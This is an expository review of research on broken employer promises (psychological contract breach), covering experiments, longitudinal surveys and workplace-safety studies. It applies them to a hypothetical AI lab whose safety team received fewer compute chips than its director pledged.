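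In the first experiment, 558 undergraduates imagined themselves as job candidates. According to ABC News' *Does Your Boss Break Promises?* (2009), half read that a recruiter had made seven specific promises, including bonuses, training and support with personal problems. The other half read about no promises. Each student then read what the employer had delivered three years later, which was either all seven inducements, five or only three. In two of the six resulting versions, the employer delivers the same three inducements, after promising seven in one version and nothing in the other.

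The second experiment used the same story with 441 employees in various occupations. Before reading it, they said how likely they thought an employer was to provide each of the seven inducements. Montes and Zweig could then adjust for the possibility that some people expect more from any job, whatever a recruiter says.

The third study had 383 participants, described in the abstract as employees. ABC News reports that they were students at the University of Waterloo in Canada whose courses included four months of paid work. The students rated what their employers had promised before they started. Three months into the job, they reported what they had received and how far they felt the employer had broken its promises.

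In all three studies, perceptions of breach depended mainly on what the employer delivered and did not match the gap between promise and delivery. Promises also played a negligible part in predicting feelings of violation and employees' intentions. McGuffin describes these intentions, in the university statement *Do promises matter to employees?*, as staying with the organisation and doing more to help it than the job requires.

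People who saw no promise also perceived a breach when the employer delivered only three of the seven inducements. If breach were simply the difference between what was promised and what was delivered, they should have reported none. Montes and Zweig concluded that the concept of breach might not be useful if promises have so little effect. Researchers had used promises to distinguish the psychological contract from ordinary expectations about a job.

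A defender of the concept could reply that candidates still have some promises in mind when a recruiter says nothing, because most people know roughly what a decent job includes. Chaudhry and Tekleab (2013), in *A Social Exchange Model of Psychological Contract Fulfillment*, give the example of an employee who had orientation training in an earlier job and so expects it in the next. Under Rousseau's definition, an employee can believe in a promise that the employer only implied. If many readers in the silent condition believed in such a promise, the two groups differed less than Montes and Zweig intended, and the effect of promising would look smaller than it is. Their second experiment reduces this worry because the result held after they adjusted for expectations, though people may not have thought of everything they took for granted.

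The reply also limits how far the result applies to an AI lab. The team at the second lab may assume it will get plenty of compute and accuse the lab of a breach as readily as Ruth does. In that case, her director's explicit figure would add little.

A promise can also have opposite effects depending on whether the employer keeps it. Suppose a kept promise raises trust by half a point and a broken one lowers it by half a point. A researcher who averaged over equal numbers of both would wrongly conclude that promises have no effect on trust. The equation above could produce this error because it uses the same b1 for every level of delivery. Adding a term for the promise multiplied by the delivery would fix this, as would looking only at people who received too little. Montes and Zweig found that perceptions of breach did not follow the gap between promise and delivery, which counts against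 a large effect of this kind on breach. It is less clear that their finding rules one out for trust.

The size of the gap seems less of a problem. An employer that delivers three of seven promised inducements has failed to deliver 57% of what it promised, compared with 70% for Ruth's lab. Still, Montes herself told ABC News that employees would "definitely start reacting" if organisations made outrageous promises.

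Chaudhry and Tekleab compared kept promises with met expectations in two studies. Met expectations better predicted employees' emotional attachment to the organisation, while kept promises better predicted turnover. They had argued beforehand that employees appreciate a benefit more if the employer did not have to provide it. They also said that two earlier studies may have overstated the importance of promises relative to expectations because their questions about obligations were more specific and outnumbered those about expectations.

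Chaudhry and Tekleab's finding on turnover suggests that promises may matter more to whether people leave than Montes and Zweig's results on intentions imply. But asking people whether their employer kept its promises again combines promise and delivery, so the finding does not come from comparing people who received equal amounts. Chaudhry and Tekleab describe their work on this point as exploratory.

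### A false promise in a game for money

*Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) reports an experiment that does have a control group without a promise, and its result is much less favourable to people who break their word. The 262 participants, nearly all aged 19 to 22, played seven rounds of a game with what they thought was another participant.

In each round, the participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to the partner. If the participant passed it, the money tripled to $18 and the partner decided how much to return. The researchers scripted the partner to return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the other five. Participants saw the partner's decision every round, even when they had kept their money, so everyone saw the same behaviour.

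Half the participants received a handwritten note from their partner before each of the first two rounds. In the first note, the partner promised to return $12, and in the second, the partner promised to really do so this time. The other participants received a sheet on which the partner had ticked a box for "no message". Before the third round, some participants in each half received a promise, an apology or both. The partner promised to return $9 in every round from then on, and kept that promise.

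After the game, participants rated the partner's trustworthiness, integrity, honesty and reliability. The table shows their average ratings on a scale where 7 is the best score.

| Message before round 3 | No messages before rounds 1 and 2 | False promises before rounds 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.48 | 2.21 |
| Promise | 4.77 | 2.65 |
| Apology | 3.99 | 2.31 |
| Promise and apology | 4.85 | 2.64 |

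The top row compares people who saw the same behaviour with and without a broken promise. The 31 participants who had received false promises rated the partner 1.27 points lower than the 30 who had received no messages. The difference is about 0.9 standard deviations, a large effect for this research.

The false promises worked at first, and the damage appeared later. In the second round, participants who had received false promises were 35 percentage points more likely to pass their money than those who had received no messages. By the third round, the two groups were equally unwilling to pass. The partner then began to return $9 every time, and participants who had received no messages soon started passing again. Those who had received false promises took longer. They were 15 points less likely to pass in the fourth round, 30 points in the fifth and 36 in the sixth.

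Some of the lost trust may have come from lost money. People who received false promises believed them, so they passed more often and earned only $1.60 a round in the first two rounds, compared with $3.10 for those who received no messages. Employees can also lose by relying on a promise. If a researcher turns down a university job because a lab promised her 1,000 chips, and the lab doesn't deliver them, she has lost the job as well as the chips. That loss is part of the harm the broken promise does, which suggests that a broken promise nobody relied on would do less harm.

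The partner was also an especially bad promise-breaker, who had the $18 in hand and could easily have returned $12, but returned nothing and then repeated the promise. Morrison and Robinson would call this reneging out of unwillingness. We can learn little from it about a director who made a promise in good faith and whose supplier then failed to deliver.

Schweitzer and colleagues also found that, among participants who had received no false promises, the new promise before the third round raised the final rating from 3.48 to 4.77, a gain of 1.29 points. The gain from a kept promise was therefore almost exactly as large as the loss from a broken one, though the two are not strictly comparable because the promises concerned different sums and different rounds. Someone who looked only at the average effect of promising in this game could easily conclude that promises do nothing.

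A later promise had much less effect when it came from a partner who had already lied. In the third round, it made participants 58 percentage points more likely to pass if they had not received false promises, but only about 7 points more likely if they had. The apology had no significant effect in either group. If employees react the same way, a safety team whose lab has broken one pledge of compute will put little trust in another until the compute arrives.

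People have some reason to rely on a promise. *Promises on the go* reports two field experiments with 406 German students at a university cafeteria. Of those who promised to pay back at least half of €4, 63% did so, although breaking the promise had no foreseeable penalty. In a control group that simply chose whether to return the money, 22% paid money back. The comparison measures how a promise affects the person who makes it, but not how the person who was promised the money feels when it doesn't arrive.

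### Experiments with a broken promise but no control

Kube, Maréchal and Puppe (2010), in *Do Wage Cuts Damage Work Morale?*, studied a broken promise in a real job. They hired people to catalogue the library of an economics chair at a German university for one six-hour day. Posters and an email gave the projected wage as €15 an hour. Just before starting, some workers learned that they would get €10, others €20, and the rest the announced €15. The workers did not know that they were in an experiment, and the researchers had made clear that there would be no further work, so nobody had a reputation to protect.

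The 25 workers on €15 entered an average of 219 books each, and the 21 on €10 entered 173, or 21% fewer. The gap lasted all day. The workers on €10 made fewer mistakes, perhaps because they typed more slowly, but they still produced significantly fewer correct entries. The 22 workers who were unexpectedly paid €20 entered almost exactly as many books as those on €15.

*Do Wage Cuts Damage Work Morale?* is good evidence that people work less hard when an employer pays less than it announced. It does not separate the effect of the broken announcement from the effect of the lower pay, because no group of workers was told €10 from the start and then paid €10. Such a group might also have entered 173 books. The published version adds a control experiment with high monetary incentives, but that experiment does not test this possibility.

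Some indirect evidence suggests that the announcement was to blame. Student helpers at German universities usually earned about €8 an hour, and these workers had averaged about €10.50 in their last jobs, so €10 was ordinary pay and probably would not have annoyed anyone who wasn't counting on €15. But the posters said only that the wage was projected to be €15, which is weaker than a promise, so the workers may have been reacting to a disappointed expectation rather than a broken promise.

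Ayelet Gneezy and Nicholas Epley also left out this control group in experiments they published in 2014. Chicago Booth's *Don't bother doing more than you promised* describes one in which 60 undergraduates could earn money by solving up to 40 puzzles. They did not have time to solve them all, so each had a helper who promised to solve 10. The researchers had secretly told some helpers to solve 10, some 5 and some 15. Participants whose helper solved only 5 experienced a broken promise and also earned less money, and no one had a helper who solved 5 after promising nothing.

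The ratings still suggest that people used the promise as their standard, because they change sharply at the promised amount. Each puzzle paid money, so if people cared only about what they received, going from 5 puzzles to 10 should please them about as much as going from 10 to 15. Gneezy and Epley found that people judged a broken promise much more harshly than a kept one, but judged an exceeded promise hardly any better. Chicago Booth Review's *Why businesses should work to keep their promises* charts one set of happiness ratings on a scale from −5 to 5, with about −3 for a broken promise, 4 for a kept one and 3 for an exceeded one.

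Any expectation might have had the same effect as a promise. Time reports that in one of Gneezy's experiments, people were happier when someone exceeded their expectations than when someone only met them, but they were no happier when someone exceeded a promise than when someone kept it. Promises and expectations therefore seem to work differently when people get more than they were promised or expected. For a safety team with too few chips, the relevant question is whether they also work differently when people get less.

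The abstract, as reproduced in CME Outfitters' *Keep your promises but don't exceed them*, reports a final experiment on the cause of the pattern. It suggested that people give too much credit for keeping a promise, rather than too little for exceeding one. This weakens the case that breaking a promise does added harm. If people reward a kept promise with extra goodwill, someone who breaks a promise will look bad beside someone who kept one, even if the breaking itself does no damage. Compared with someone who never made a promise, and so never earned that goodwill, the promise-breaker might look only slightly worse, or no worse at all.

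### Imagined jobs and real stakes

The two studies that randomly assigned participants and compared those who received the same thing have conflicting results. Promises mattered little in Montes and Zweig's two experiments, but false promises did lasting damage in Schweitzer and colleagues' experiment. One obvious difference is that Montes and Zweig used imaginary jobs, while Schweitzer and colleagues used real money.

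Montes defended imaginary jobs to ABC News, saying that people who really picture themselves in a situation react much as they would in life. Imaginary jobs are also the only ethical way for researchers to break a serious promise about someone's career. But people may not know how they would feel. Schweitzer and colleagues point out that earlier researchers had mostly asked people to judge imaginary wrongdoers, and had found that apologies helped. Their own participants were wronged themselves, and the apology did not restore their trust. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that the apology was badly worded and that people who have actually lost something are harder to win over.

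*Perceptions of Broken Promises in the Workplace* (Marto, 2022), a later experiment with imaginary jobs, gives another reason for caution. In each of its four scenarios, an employer broke a promise about pay or flexible hours, either intentionally or unintentionally, so there was no control without a promise. Marto found that intention had no significant relationship with job satisfaction or plans to leave. Morrison and Robinson's model, however, predicts that the reason for a breach affects how people feel about it. Lisa Schurer Lambert, one of the three researchers who had called for a wider concept of breach, also told ABC News that employees will understand a shortfall if management makes an honest effort. Either the model and Lambert are wrong about this, or people find it hard to resent an imaginary employer.

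Experiments with real stakes also have drawbacks. Epley told Government Executive (2014) that the promises in his laboratory experiment might be less realistic than promises made outside it, though he found that experiment the most convincing of the series. The players in Schweitzer and colleagues' game were anonymous and had no history together. Their partner also gave them nothing in the first two rounds, while an employer that breaks a promise usually keeps paying salaries. Montes and Zweig's third study is closer to ordinary employment, and its results agree with those from their studies of imaginary jobs. But its participants were on short placements and probably cared less about broken promises than someone who has moved across the world for a job.

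The studies may also disagree because the researchers measured different things. Montes and Zweig asked about breach, feelings of violation and intentions. Schweitzer and colleagues asked whether the partner was honest and reliable, and observed whether people risked money on that partner. A false promise is direct evidence about someone's honesty but much weaker evidence about whether a job is worth keeping, which depends on the pay, the work and the alternatives. Ruth could conclude that her director's figures are worthless and still not want to leave.

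### From private inducements to a public pledge

All of these experiments concern things people wanted for themselves, such as bonuses, training, wages or a share of $18. None involves a public pledge of resources for a cause, so applying their findings to a lab's pledge of compute for safety is a matter of judgement.

A broken pledge may well do more damage, for several reasons. Someone who joins a lab to make AI safer needs to judge whether its leaders mean what they say about safety, and this kind of judgement suffered in Schweitzer and colleagues' game. A public pledge may also persuade people to take a job or defend the lab to sceptical friends, and they cannot easily undo either. A published figure is harder to forget than a remark in an interview, so staff are less likely to revise their memory of it.

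There are also reasons to expect less damage. A public pledge is not made to any one employee, and few employees can check whether the company has kept it. Safety researchers may also believe that a lab owes their work plenty of compute whether or not it has pledged any, so they would object to 300 chips at either lab.

On balance, the comparison of equal deliveries supports a modest form of the added-harm hypothesis. People's feelings about a job seem to depend more on what they receive than on what they were promised, so 700 more chips would probably do more for Ruth's team than a more careful promise would have. When the delivery is the same, a broken promise can still reduce trust in the person who made it, at least when that person could clearly have kept it. There is little sign that it greatly increases plans to leave, although the evidence on this comes from imaginary jobs and short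 placements. A director who can spare only 300 chips would therefore do better to promise 300, mainly so that the team will believe the next figure he gives them.

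## Studies that follow employees over time

Suppose a researcher had asked Ruth about her plans when she joined the lab, again after six months and again after a year. The researcher could then see whether she began to think about leaving before or after she noticed that her team had 300 chips instead of the promised 1,000. Comparing her answers with her own earlier ones would also help, since some people find fault with every employer. If the lab shared its personnel records, the researcher would know whether she had resigned, instead of relying on what she said she might do.

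Repeated surveys can rule out some explanations that a single survey leaves open, but they still don't prove that a breach caused what came after it. A third factor, such as a bad manager, may have caused both.

### Broken promises in the first years of a job

In *Violating the Psychological Contract*, Robinson and Rousseau (1994) surveyed 128 management graduates twice, at graduation, just after employers had recruited them, and two years later. By the second survey, 54.8% said their employer had violated the psychological contract. The paper predates the distinction between violation and breach, and its "violation" is what later work calls breach. Graduates who reported a violation trusted their employer less, were less satisfied and less inclined to stay, and were more likely to have left already.

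It is uncertain whether the graduates perceived broken promises before they left, because they reported them only in the second survey, when some had already gone. A person who left for a better salary may remember the old employer as less honest than it was. Also, since 54.8% of these well-qualified recruits perceived a breach within two years, finding that someone who resigned had perceived one does not by itself explain much about the resignation.

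*Changing Obligations and the Psychological Contract* (Robinson, Kraatz and Rousseau, 1994), another two-year study of business school alumni, found that people came to believe they owed their employer less and their employer owed them more. When an employer failed to keep its commitments, employees felt some of their own obligations less strongly. After two years, Ruth might think that the lab owes her more than the 1,000 chips her director mentioned, and that she owes it fewer late evenings.

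Robinson and Morrison (2000) studied who perceives a breach. They surveyed 147 managers just before the managers started a new job and again 18 months later. Managers were more likely to perceive a breach if the organisation was performing badly, if they said their own performance was poor, or if they had met few people from the organisation before they were hired. They were also more likely to perceive one if they had no formal induction or if a former employer had broken promises to them.

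Managers who had many other job options when they were hired were also more likely to perceive a breach later. This fits the idea of vigilance, since knowing that an employer isn't keeping its promises is more useful to someone who can easily leave. Safety researchers with several outside offers may therefore be quicker to notice that promised compute is missing and to resign over it.

Robinson and Morrison also tested when a breach turns into violation, in the later sense of anger and betrayal. Managers had the most intense feelings when they thought the employer had deliberately broken its promise and had treated them unfairly in the process. Those who thought the breach was deliberate but that the employer had dealt with them openly and considerately were less angry.

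### Whether breach comes before plans to leave

*The longitudinal mediating role of career compromise between psychological contract breach* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) followed 295 nurses with master's degrees who had just started work at 14 Chinese hospitals. In their first month, after six months and after a year, the nurses answered questions about psychological contract breach and their plans to leave. Reported breach and plans to leave both rose steadily over the year.

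To work out which came first, Li and colleagues estimated two equations at the same time. In simplified form they are:

plans to leave at month 6 = s × plans to leave at month 1 + b × breach at month 1

breach at month 6 = t × breach at month 1 + r × plans to leave at month 1

The terms with s and t account for people's tendency to stay much as they were. The term b measures whether early breach predicts later plans to leave among nurses who began with the same plans, and r measures the reverse. If breach comes first, b should be clearly positive and r close to zero.

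Li and colleagues found roughly this pattern. They estimated b at 0.18 for the first six months and 0.16 for the next six, while r was 0.05 and 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. But in a direct test, b was not reliably larger than r, so the data favour one order of events without establishing it.

The effect is also small. A nurse whose breach score was one standard deviation above average in her first month would score about half a point higher on plans to leave at six months, on a scale from 6 to 24. The correlation between breach and plans to leave within each of the three surveys looks much larger, at about 0.6. Li and colleagues suggest that much of that correlation reflects lasting differences between people. Their equations do not completely remove those differences, and they say a model that did would be a stricter test. Another possibility is that people react to a breach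 within days and have partly calmed down six months later.

Breach was linked to plans to leave partly through "career compromise", which means lowering one's ambitions to fit what is available. Nurses who perceived a breach early on tended to have given up more of their hopes for research or specialist work by month six, and this predicted stronger plans to leave at month twelve. Li and colleagues calculate that this path accounts for less than 5% of the rise in plans to leave. Still, Ruth might go through the same process, switching to smaller experiments that fit on 300 chips and only later deciding that she doesn't want to spend her career on them.

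Over shorter periods, perceived breach and bad behaviour at work seem to influence each other. *Let's get cynical about this!* reports 904 daily observations from 103 employees in the United States. Bad behaviour towards the organisation or a supervisor, which researchers usually treat as a response to breach, also made people more likely to perceive a breach afterwards. The suggested reason is that behaving badly lowers people's self-esteem, which makes them more cynical about the organisation. An employee could therefore get into a loop in which perceiving one broken promise leads to bad behaviour, which makes them more likely to perceive another.

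### Recorded departures

Michael Clinton and David Guest's 2014 study of the Royal Air Force supplied the large sample that dominates the later meta-analysis of actual turnover. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Trust Tramples Turnover*, they matched about 6,000 responses to a 2008 survey with each person's administrative record in 2010. The survey asked which obligations the air force had met, such as time off and support for families. People who reported more breach were more likely to have quit two years later.

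This design improves on the graduate survey because everyone described the broken promises before anyone in the sample had left, so leaving could not have biased their memories of the air force.

Clinton and Guest also found that people who regarded the air force as fair and trustworthy were less likely to have left, even when it had not met its obligations. Trust may make people less likely to leave whether or not their employer has kept its promises, so this finding does not show that trust protects an employer that breaks them. Breach may also lower trust, in which case the people who still trust their employer after a breach are those the breach affected least.

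*Psychological contract breach and voluntary turnover among newcomers* (Lapointe and Vandenberghe, 2021) looked instead at trust in the immediate supervisor. It surveyed Canadian employees in their first year at an organisation, many of them nurses or lawyers, and asked eight months later whether they had left. Of the 243 who replied, about 15% had left voluntarily. The correlation between breach and leaving was 0.16, a little above the range of 0.05 to 0.13 that Topa and colleagues report from meta-analyses.

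Lapointe and Vandenberghe found that newcomers who perceived a breach rated their supervisor as less competent, less caring and, above all, lower in integrity. Only the integrity rating clearly linked breach to leaving. Among newcomers who perceived equal breach, the odds of leaving roughly doubled with each point lower on the five-point integrity scale. Lapointe and Vandenberghe attribute this to intention, since an incompetent supervisor may have tried to keep a promise and failed, whereas one without integrity chose not to keep it.

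The newcomers rated breach and their supervisor in the same questionnaire, so they may have disliked the supervisor before they noticed any broken promises. If the explanation is right, however, Ruth may think less of her research director because of the missing chips, even if the chief executive took them away.

### Prior trust as a buffer or an amplifier

In *Trust and Breach of the Psychological Contract* (1996), Sandra Robinson surveyed 125 newly hired managers three times over two and a half years. Those who trusted their employer more when they were hired were less likely to perceive a breach 18 months later. When they did perceive one, they lost less trust than managers who had trusted the employer less at the start. Loss of trust partly explained why managers who perceived a breach went on to contribute less to the organisation.

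Robinson explains this by people's tendency to see what they expect to see. A manager who trusts the employer looks for an innocent reason why a promised bonus is late, while one who doesn't takes the delay as proof of bad faith. The limits of the scale are unlikely to explain the result. People who start with little trust have less room to fall on the scale, which would make their losses look smaller, but Robinson found that their losses were larger.

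Other researchers have found that employees with strong ties to their employer react worse to unfair treatment or a breach. Brockner, Tyler and Cooper-Schneider (1992) studied employees who had survived layoffs and members of the public who had dealt with legal authorities. In both groups, the people who had been most committed to the institution reacted most negatively when they thought it had treated people unfairly. Similarly, *Importance of Psychological Contract Breach and Employee Engagement* (2018), a student summary of research for managers, reports that breach was associated with a considerable fall in performance where employee and employer had a strong exchange relationship, and a minimal fall where the relationship was weak.

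Lapointe and Vandenberghe's study of newcomers supports the same conclusion. A breach damaged the supervisor's standing less among newcomers who often feel distress, fear or irritation, and was less likely to lead them to leave. Lapointe and Vandenberghe think such people expect the worst, so a broken promise does not surprise them. If so, people who expected to be treated well should react more strongly to a breach, which seems to contradict Robinson.

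Both sets of findings can be true if trust affects how employees explain a breach, and commitment affects how much it hurts once they decide that the employer acted badly. Suppose 20% of trusting employees conclude that their lab deliberately broke its word, compared with 60% of wary ones. The trusting employees are also more committed, so those who reach this conclusion lose 2 points of commitment, while wary employees who reach it lose 1. If nobody else loses any, the average loss is 0.4 points among the trusting and 0.6 among the wary, so trust appears to reduce the harm from a breach. Now suppose a leaked email shows that management decided to give the promised chips to a product team. Everyone then knows the breach was deliberate, the average losses become 2 points and 1 point, and trust appears to increase the harm.

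This fits Brockner and colleagues' result well, because the committed people they studied reacted badly only when they saw unfairness. It fits the others less well. Robinson measured lost trust, the study of exchange relationships measured performance, and Lapointe and Vandenberghe measured a general outlook on life rather than trust in an employer. Some of the disagreement may come from these differences. Settling it would require measuring trust, commitment and the reason people give for the breach in the same employees, before and after the breach.

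If the reconciliation is right, a lab whose safety staff trust it has some room to fall short of its promises as long as there is an innocent explanation they can believe, but much less if they learn there isn't one.

### Daily changes and recovery

Employees' views of what they are owed change between annual surveys. Yang, Griep and Vantilborgh (2020), in *To what extent do perceptions of psychological contract breach and fulfillment fluctuate*, recruited 421 students with paid jobs at a Canadian university. Some answered every working day for up to ten days, and others once a week for four weeks. Each time, they rated how far their employer owed them each of 26 inducements and how far it had delivered each one. Most of the variation in the ratings came from people changing their answers over time, rather than from differences between people.

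In the daily surveys, when a person's ratings of what was owed and what was delivered started far apart, they moved closer together. Each influenced the other, but delivery affected the sense of obligation more than the reverse. The weekly results were less clear, and people with a large gap tended to swing between feeling that they had received less than they were owed and feeling that they had received more.

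If Ruth is like these students, working with 300 chips will gradually lower the number she thinks the lab owes her. But the alumni in Robinson and colleagues' study came to think over two years that their employers owed them more, so a drop over ten days may not last. The students also had jobs such as waiting tables and office support, where few people would have chosen their employer because of one large promise.

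Yang and colleagues found that ratings were less steady for inducements the employer had promised explicitly. They had expected the opposite, since a stated promise leaves less room for interpretation. One possible reason is that an explicit promise gives people something definite to check each day. If so, a lab that publishes a figure for compute should not assume that staff ratings will then hold steady.

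Solinger, Hofmans and colleagues (2016), in *Bouncing back from psychological contract breach*, studied how people recover from a particular breach. They repeatedly measured the commitment of 109 young academics who were changing jobs and reported a breach, for up to ten weeks after the first one. Some bounced back and others did much less well. Recovery was related to the emotional impact of the breach and to how supported people felt by the organisation afterwards. Commitment did not recover in a straight line, and Solinger and colleagues concluded that recovery is more complicated than existing theory assumed.

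The theory they were testing is the post-violation model, which Tomprou, Rousseau and Hansen published in 2015. It treats the injured employee as someone trying to close the gap between what they were owed and what they got, and to get rid of the bad feelings that came with it. The model has four outcomes, which might look like this for Ruth:

- thriving, if the lab gives her team a guaranteed allocation and a say in how it divides chips, and she ends up with a better deal than before;
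- reactivation, if the 1,000 chips arrive and the old understanding resumes;
- impairment, if she stays but expects less from the lab and does less for it;
- dissolution, if she stops believing that she and the lab owe each other anything, whether or not she resigns.

The academics Solinger and colleagues studied are closer to safety researchers than most samples in this field, but the study lasted only ten weeks, and a breach event is usually over by then. Ruth's shortage continues, and she faces it again every time an experiment waits in the queue, which makes it hard for her to recover.

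### Explanations, apologies, denials and late delivery

If people's anger about a breach depends on why they think it happened, what an employer says afterwards should affect their recovery. Achnak, Schippers and Vantilborgh (2021), in *To deny, to justify, or to apologize*, tested this on 105 Belgian psychology students. The students solved number puzzles for tokens worth €0.10 each. Halfway through, the experimenter announced that they would not be paid but had to carry on. A comparison group kept earning money. After one more block of puzzles, the students who had lost their pay heard a denial, an apology, one of two kinds of justification, or nothing.

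The two justifications differed in whether they excused the experimenter. Achnak and colleagues give workplace examples of each. An employer that cannot offer flexible hours may blame a sudden rush of customers, which is outside its control and will pass. Or it may say that nobody qualified is available to cover the shift, which is partly its own fault and may continue. Achnak and colleagues expected the apology and the first kind of justification to help people recover from stress, and the denial and the second kind to hinder recovery.

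The broken promise briefly raised students' heart rates, but nothing the experimenter said afterwards had a significant effect on recovery. This is only weak evidence that what is said after a broken promise makes no difference, because each group had 16 to 19 students, enough to detect only fairly large effects. The students also did not report feeling more stressed after losing the money, so there was little stress for an apology to relieve.

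Laboratory research on trust repair more often separates failures of competence from failures of integrity, as *Denial and Empathy* and *Verbal or Written?* both do. At an AI lab, a failure of competence might be a bad forecast of how many chips it would have, and a failure of integrity might be a decision to give the safety team's chips to someone else. Robinson and Morrison's data on managers suggest that an honest explanation can help after a bad forecast, since it removes the suspicion that the lab broke its promise deliberately. If the lab did choose to give the chips away, an honest explanation confirms that suspicion.

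According to Achnak and colleagues, a denial leaves employees unsure what they can count on in future. It is also risky when staff can check the facts. Ruth can count her chips, so if a director told her that the lab had kept its promise, she would probably lose whatever trust she still had in him. A denial would be harder to disprove if the promise were for a percentage of the whole company's compute.

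There is much less evidence on late delivery, probably the remedy Ruth would choose. Achnak and colleagues cite research in which compensation together with a sincere apology repaired trust more effectively. In Schweitzer and colleagues' money game, a steady run of repayments restored trust if the partner had only kept the money, but trust never fully recovered if the partner had also made false promises. Lapointe and Vandenberghe cite Conway, Guest and Trenberth's 2011 surveys, among other work, for the view that a breach can have lasting effects that are hard to repair. If the missing 700 chips arrive in month ten, Ruth can run her experiments, but she can't get back the papers she would have written in the meantime.

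### Employees who stop answering

All of these studies lose participants, and the people they lose may be the ones who matter most. Lapointe and Vandenberghe began with 663 newcomers and heard from 243 of them eight months later. They found that each extra point of perceived breach, on a five-point scale, lowered the odds of answering the second survey by about a quarter.

The correlation of 0.16 between breach and leaving would be too low if the missing people with high breach scores had mostly resigned, and too high if they were still in their jobs but too fed up to fill in another questionnaire.

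In Li and colleagues' study, 72 of the 367 nurses dropped out. Their first scores for breach and plans to leave were similar to those of the nurses who remained in the study, but the first survey took place in the nurses' first month, before the hospitals had had much time to break promises. A nurse who was content in September, became furious in January and was gone by February would look like everyone else in that comparison. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the nurses with the strongest plans to leave may have been the most likely to drop out.

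Dropout can also create the appearance of recovery. Suppose ten safety researchers rate their commitment after a broken promise. Six score 2.5 and four score 1.25, for an average of 2. The four then resign. At the next survey the other six score 2.5 again, so the average rises by half a point although nobody has become more committed. Following each person's scores separately, as Solinger and colleagues did, avoids this mistake, but it can't show how the people who stopped answering would have scored later.

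Clinton and Guest largely avoided the problem because the air force's records showed who had left, even if they never answered another survey. The records could not show how the leavers felt in the weeks before they resigned. A researcher could learn that only by asking them at the time, or by finding them afterwards and relying on their memory.

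## Studies of promises about workplace safety and about a mission

Most of the promises described so far concerned pay, training or careers. A pledge of compute for a safety team is also a promise about safety and about a cause, and people may react differently when an employer breaks such a promise. Researchers have studied these promises less often, mostly among builders, health workers, airmen and zookeepers.

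### Safety as part of the bargain

Walker and Hutton (2006), in *The application of the psychological contract to workplace safety*, examined whether workers think of safety as an exchange. They observed training sessions with 131 employees of retail and manufacturing companies and looked for remarks that tied what the employer owed to what staff owed in return. A hypothetical example is "If they fix the guard, I'll use the machine properly." Walker and Hutton concluded that workers have a psychological contract of safety, a set of beliefs about mutual safety obligations that rest on explicit or implied promises. They turned these obligations into a questionnaire and validated them with a sample of 33 safety staff.

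In *A Psychological Contract for Health & Safety*, Burns and Conchie used a shorter list of 15 employer obligations, such as protective equipment, training about risks and the investigation of accidents. They asked staff in Britain's National Health Service, at a gas plant and at a road construction company to rate from 1 to 5 how far their employer was obliged to provide each item and how far it had done so. They subtracted the first rating from the second, so a negative score means the employer fell short.

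| Group | People | Average score | Correlation with trust in line manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health staff | 49 | −0.71 | 0.52 |
| Gas plant staff | 46 | −0.66 | 0.57 |
| Road builders | 60 | −0.25 | 0.15 |

All three groups reported a small shortfall on every item. Among the health staff and gas workers, those who reported a smaller shortfall trusted their manager considerably more on safety. This link is almost as strong as the one Zhao and colleagues found between breach in general and mistrust, so their finding seems to hold for promises about safety too.

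It is less clear whether the finding applies to the road builders, whose correlation was not statistically significant. Burns and Conchie suggest that the road builders' psychological contract with the company is less well defined because they move between projects and often work for small subcontractors. The ratings support this, since the road builders disagreed more about what the company owed them than about what it had delivered. The sample is also small, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4.

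The gas workers' largest shortfall, −1.22, was in how far the company considered safety when it promoted people. Staff learn from promotions what the company rewards, even though considering safety in promotions doesn't directly protect anyone. An AI lab's safety team learns something similar from how the lab allocates compute, because everyone can see which groups get chips when there are not enough for all.

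### Whether a breach makes people less careful

Workplace safety researchers mostly study whether people follow the rules after a breach. Walker's *Outcomes associated with breach and fulfillment of the psychological contract of safety* (2013) found that health care employees who perceived more breach were less committed to their own safety obligations. *Psychological Contract of Safety and Construction Worker Behavior* (2021) used 389 sets of data from workers and their supervisors on 15 building projects. Workers who thought their supervisor had met safety obligations to them followed safety rules more closely and did more for safety than the rules required. This was partly because they trusted the supervisor on safety and partly because they felt more responsible for it themselves. *A cross-cultural validation of the psychological contract of safety on construction sites* (Newaz, Wang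 and colleagues, 2021) found that the same model worked in Australia and China, with a stronger link to behaviour among the Chinese workers.

These studies do not settle the direction of cause and effect. Newaz, Davis and colleagues (2019) argue in *Using a psychological contract of safety to predict safety climate* that the safety climate, workers' shared view of how seriously the site takes safety, improves when supervisors and workers meet their obligations to each other. Burns and Conchie think that a good climate leads to kept promises. In *The psychological contract*, another paper with data from a very large construction project, Newaz, Davis and colleagues (2019) treat the contract as the link between climate and behaviour, which also seems to put climate first. All three accounts predict the same correlations. *Safety at sea*, a doctoral thesis on merchant seafarers, gives a further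 reason for caution, because its results from a single point in time fitted psychological contract theory but its results over time ran in the opposite direction.

The largest survey asked 1,593 airmen in a European air force about ordinary inducements: job content, careers, social atmosphere, policies, work–life balance and rewards. The airmen rated separately how much the service had promised and how much it had delivered, so one can apply the earlier equation with plans to leave as the outcome. Here b1 is the effect of the promise and b2 is the effect of the delivery.

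For job content, plans to leave fell by 0.45 when promise and delivery both rose by a point, so b1 + b2 = −0.45. They rose by 0.71 when the promise rose by a point and the delivery fell by a point, so b1 − b2 = 0.71. Together these give b1 = 0.13 and b2 = −0.58, at least near the middle of the scales. Among airmen who had received the same amount, those who reported a bigger promise had slightly stronger plans to leave, but the amount received mattered more than four times as much. For the other five inducements, b1 is between about 0.04 and 0.17, and b2 is between about −0.31 and −0.50.

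This supports the modest form of the added-harm hypothesis in a far larger sample of working adults than the experiments had. But the airmen rated everything in one sitting, so those who already wanted to leave may have remembered the promises as bigger than they were.

The gap between promise and delivery had no significant relationship with how carefully the airmen said they followed safety rules. Interviews with 41 military pilots may explain this result. The pilots did not neglect their duties after a breach, because carelessness could endanger them and their colleagues, and because many were devoted to flying, regardless of what they thought of the air force.

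*The Impact of Job Burnout on Employees’ Safety Behavior* cites contrary research, in which violation predicted less compliance with safety rules. The kind of promise may matter. An airman who misses a promotion has no reason to think that safety has become less important, but a builder whose company never supplies the harnesses it promised may well conclude that nobody there cares about safety. A shortage of compute for safety research is closer to the missing harnesses.

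### Managers who are inconsistent about safety

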